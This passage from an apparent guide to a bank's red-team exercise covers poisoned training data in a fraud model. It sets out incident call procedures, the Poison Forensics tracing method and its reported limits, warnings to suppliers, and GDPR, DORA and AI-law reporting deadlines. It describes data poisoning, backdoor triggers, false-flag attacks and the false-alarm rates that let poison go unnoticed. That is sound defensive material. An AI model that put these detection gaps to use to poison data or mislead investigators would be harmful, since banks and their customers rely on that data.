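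The framework also contains a sample playbook for poisoned training data, written so that software can run parts of it. A program scans the dataset for unusual labels or changes in the data's distribution. A person then reviews the program's scores, compares the results with known patterns of poisoning and decides whether poisoning is likely. This playbook covers only detection, whereas the framework's playbook for attacks on an AI agent's memory also covers isolating the affected session, alerting the response team and removing the malicious entries.

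The bank can add the framework's recovery steps to the playbook. It should also add a step after the scan and before the review for checking the scan's results against the manifest. The reviewer would then have 30 payments to judge instead of 230.

### Who calls whom

The ECB tells control teams to define their communication channels in advance and to consult senior management over secure ones, but it prescribes neither a fallback channel nor a phrase for real events. The bank can fill the gap with ordinary incident practice. Everyone on the control team and the red team could carry a printed card with phone numbers and follow this sequence:

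1. *Call.* Anyone who finds activity that the manifest and the log can't explain phones the control team lead, or the deputy if the lead doesn't answer. They use mobile phones that don't depend on the bank's network, because an intruder may be reading its email and chat.
2. *Confirm.* The caller says "real event" and a code word chosen for this exercise. The lead hangs up and calls back on the number printed on the card.
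3. *Freeze.* The lead orders the red team to stop. The testers report their last action and leave everything in place, since cleaning up could destroy evidence. The control team suspends the lent account but leaves the training filter on.
4. *Protect the model.* The promotion owner halts training and promotion.
5. *Keep the evidence.* An engineer copies the suspicious records, the payment system's originals, the access logs, and the current and earlier models. The control team adds the manifest and the red team's log.
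6. *Compare.* The control team has two hours to match the activity to the exercise.
7. *Tell the blue team.* If anything remains unexplained, the lead tells the head of the blue team about the exercise and hands over the list of planted records, accounts and times.
8. *Hand over command.* The bank's incident commander takes charge. The control team lead becomes an adviser and can't restart the exercise without the commander's agreement.

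The order of the fifth step matters. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containing an attack, and recording who has handled the evidence. If the engineers deleted the 30 payments first, they might never learn how the payments got in. The blue team should save its own evidence too. In its *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the ECB asks for test reports to include evidence such as ticket numbers and times, log references, alerts and escalation measures. An investigator of a real attack would need the same items.

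The code word makes it easy to declare a real event, and a false declaration only pauses the exercise. There should be no code word for declaring that an intrusion is only a drill, because an attacker would gain a great deal by convincing the blue team of this. The blue team should accept that message only from the control team, and only for activity the control team has matched to the exercise.

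If the evidence points to someone on the control team, the caller should go to the internal auditors instead. If the blue team finds the 30 payments first, it follows its usual incident procedure. The control team, which can read the alert queue, then starts with the freeze.

### Tracing an error back to the training data

Sometimes the bank has no suspicious records to start from, only a suspicious mistake, such as the model approving a fraud that it should easily have caught. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for tracing such an error back to the training records that caused it. The investigator needs the model, its training data, the input and the wrong answer. The method then works by elimination:

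1. For every training record, estimate how the model's final layer would change if the model forgot that record.
2. Divide the records into two groups according to these estimates.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one group, and see whether the copy is still at least as confident in the wrong answer. If it is, that group is innocent, and the investigator sets it aside.
4. Divide the remaining records and repeat until no more innocent groups can be removed.

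The third step compares the model's loss before and after forgetting. Here, a low loss means the model is confident in the wrong answer. In one experiment on small images, the average loss started at 0.09, or about 91% confidence. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent group and rose to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence, when it forgot the poisoned one.

The method looks at groups of records because a single poisoned record usually has little effect. When Shan and colleagues tried an older technique that scores each record separately, its precision and recall were both below 69%. On a larger dataset, it hadn't finished after running for 15 days on four GPUs.

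They tested their own method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 errors for each. At least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. The largest dataset had 2.6 million images, more than the number of payments in the bank's training window, and the method took about three and a half hours to process it on one machine. The dataset most like the bank's was a table of 600,000 software files with 2,351 features each, which took just under an hour.

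The poisoned records it missed seemed to contribute less to the attack. In an attack on face recognition, removing the missed records before training lowered the attack's success by only 0.08%, while removing the same number of poisoned records chosen at random lowered it by 1.02%.

The method can also help show that an error was not caused by poisoning. An ordinary mistake tends to depend on much of the training data, so forgetting either of the first two groups changes it. The method produced no false positives in tests on 100 ordinary mistakes from each of five datasets, or on inputs that attackers had altered to fool a clean model.

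The bank shouldn't expect such good results at first. In the image attacks that used false labels, poison made up 10% of the training data by default, while 30 payments would be 0.0015% of the bank's training data. The method also relies on calculations that suit neural networks, so a fraud model built from decision trees would need a different tool.

The imbalance between genuine and fraudulent payments also causes problems. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested Shan's method on unbalanced image data in which the attacker's chosen label was a common one. The method found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. At the bank, 99.5% of payments are genuine, and "genuine" is the label a fraudster wants. The same false-alarm rate would flag about 376,000 clean payments.

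Jia and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.8% by scoring each record twice. One score measures how much the record contributed to the wrong answer, and the other measures how much it contributed to giving the same label to an unrelated input. An ordinary record with that label contributes to both, while a poisoned one contributes mainly to the wrong answer. Even 0.8% would mean about 16,000 payments at the bank. The method also needs versions of the model saved during training, which the bank would have to start saving before an attack. It doesn't work for attacks that make a model worse at everything.

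Later methods have done well in laboratory tests, mostly with a larger share of poison than the bank would face. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly 100% precision in finding the poisoned 5% of 5,000 examples used to fine-tune a language model. Gradient-based methods, which measure how each example changes the model's weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval when 1% of the training images contained a trigger. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a tool for code-completion models. It missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples and in one case wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean ones. At that rate, the bank would wrongly flag 1,000 payments.

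The bank can use the exercise to test such tools on its own data. It can take a fraudulent test transaction with merchant code 4471 that the poisoned model approved, run the tool on the copy, and count how many of the 200 planted records the tool finds. If the tool finds few of them, the bank has little reason to trust it to find 30 unknown ones.

### Suppliers and other users of the data

A successful trace identifies the altered records but not who altered them. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker designs an error so that the trace leads to an innocent data supplier, so they want reliable records of where the data came from and human confirmation before anyone makes a lasting decision. When several organisations contribute training data, as in *UTrace* (2024), a wrong accusation could also end a useful partnership.

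If the 30 payments came through the payment processor, the bank should phone its contact there, give the transaction numbers and ask for the processor's own records. It shouldn't accuse the processor, because the fault could lie with either company or with an intruder who has access to both. The bank should call early because the processor may be sending similar records to other banks.

The bank also has to warn the other users of its data. Data lineage shows which departments and outside partners received the affected tables. The bank should tell them which records are suspect, when those records arrived and what it doesn't yet know. They can then stop using a model until the investigation ends, or exclude the 30 payments and retrain. If the bank later finds an innocent explanation, it should tell the same people, or they may go on excluding good data.

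The bank also has to review the poisoned model's decisions about customers, and the law may require the bank to tell customers if an intruder read or changed their data.

Security teams often share the signs of an attack so that others can look for them. The Coalition for Secure AI advises removing personal data first. At the bank, a description of how the records got in would be more useful to others than the payments themselves and would reveal less about customers.

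### Reporting deadlines

The Coalition for Secure AI names three sets of EU rules with strict deadlines: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for personal data, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for financial firms, and the NIS2 directive for critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act adds duties for some AI companies, as do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws described in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

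| Rule | Whom it binds | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| DORA | Banks, insurers, payment firms and most other EU financial firms | First notice within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it; an update within 72 hours of that notice; a final report within a month of the update |
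| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident; a fuller notice within 72 hours; a final report a month after that notice |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident, with shorter limits for deaths and major disruption |
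| SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally expensive AI models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, with annual revenue above $500 million, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours for a critical safety incident |

DORA and the GDPR matter most to the invented bank, assuming it operates in the EU. NIS2 also covers banking, but banks follow DORA's reporting rules instead. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud. The American laws don't apply to a bank that trains only a fraud classifier. Even the developers they cover don't have to report every poisoning attack. Under SB 53, for example, unauthorised changes to a model's weights count as a critical safety incident only if they result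 in death or injury.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lengthening the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The bank's lawyers should therefore check the current deadlines before each exercise.

Whether the 30 payments are reportable depends on the attacker's method. A fraudster who made 30 purchases with their own cards didn't break into anything and probably didn't cause a personal data breach, but an intruder who changed the labels on 30 customers' payments altered personal data. Under DORA, an incident that affects critical services can count as major if it involves a successful break-in that could lead to data loss.

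If the bank confirms at 11:00 on Monday that an intruder changed the labels, and classifies the incident as major at 15:00, the first DORA notice is due by 19:00 that day and any GDPR notice by 11:00 on Thursday. European data protection authorities allow a short investigation before they regard an organisation as aware of a breach, but they expect that investigation to start promptly. A control team that kept the matter secret for three days to save the exercise could put the bank in breach of both rules. The two-hour limit on deconfliction helps prevent this.

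### When the exercise itself causes harm

The ECB warns that a test on live systems can cause an outage, a crash or other damage. The bank being tested may have to report such harm even though it authorised the exercise.

The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental loss or alteration of personal data and unauthorised access to it. If a tester's script was meant to edit one planted purchase but changed every purchase at the shop, the bank has had a breach. It might not have to notify the authority if it restored the data within an hour and no customer was affected, but it would still have to document the breach. If a tester copied customers' payments to a laptop against the rules and then lost it, the bank would probably have to notify the authority, and perhaps the customers.

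DORA defines an incident as something the firm didn't plan. The 20 test purchases therefore don't count, but the accidental release of 200 poisoned payments into the live training table does. The poisoned model was in service from Saturday to Monday evening, longer than the 24-hour threshold in DORA's technical standards for major incidents. If critical services were affected, meeting one more threshold could make the incident major, such as costs above €100,000 or an effect on more than a tenth of the customers who use the service. A dozen extra missed frauds would probably fall well short of either, but the bank would still have to record the incident.

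In a supervised test, the authority's approval of the plan doesn't replace an incident report. The control team lead shouldn't decide alone whether an accident is reportable, because the lead has an interest in the exercise looking well run. The bank's lawyers can make that decision, using an account that the internal auditors have checked.
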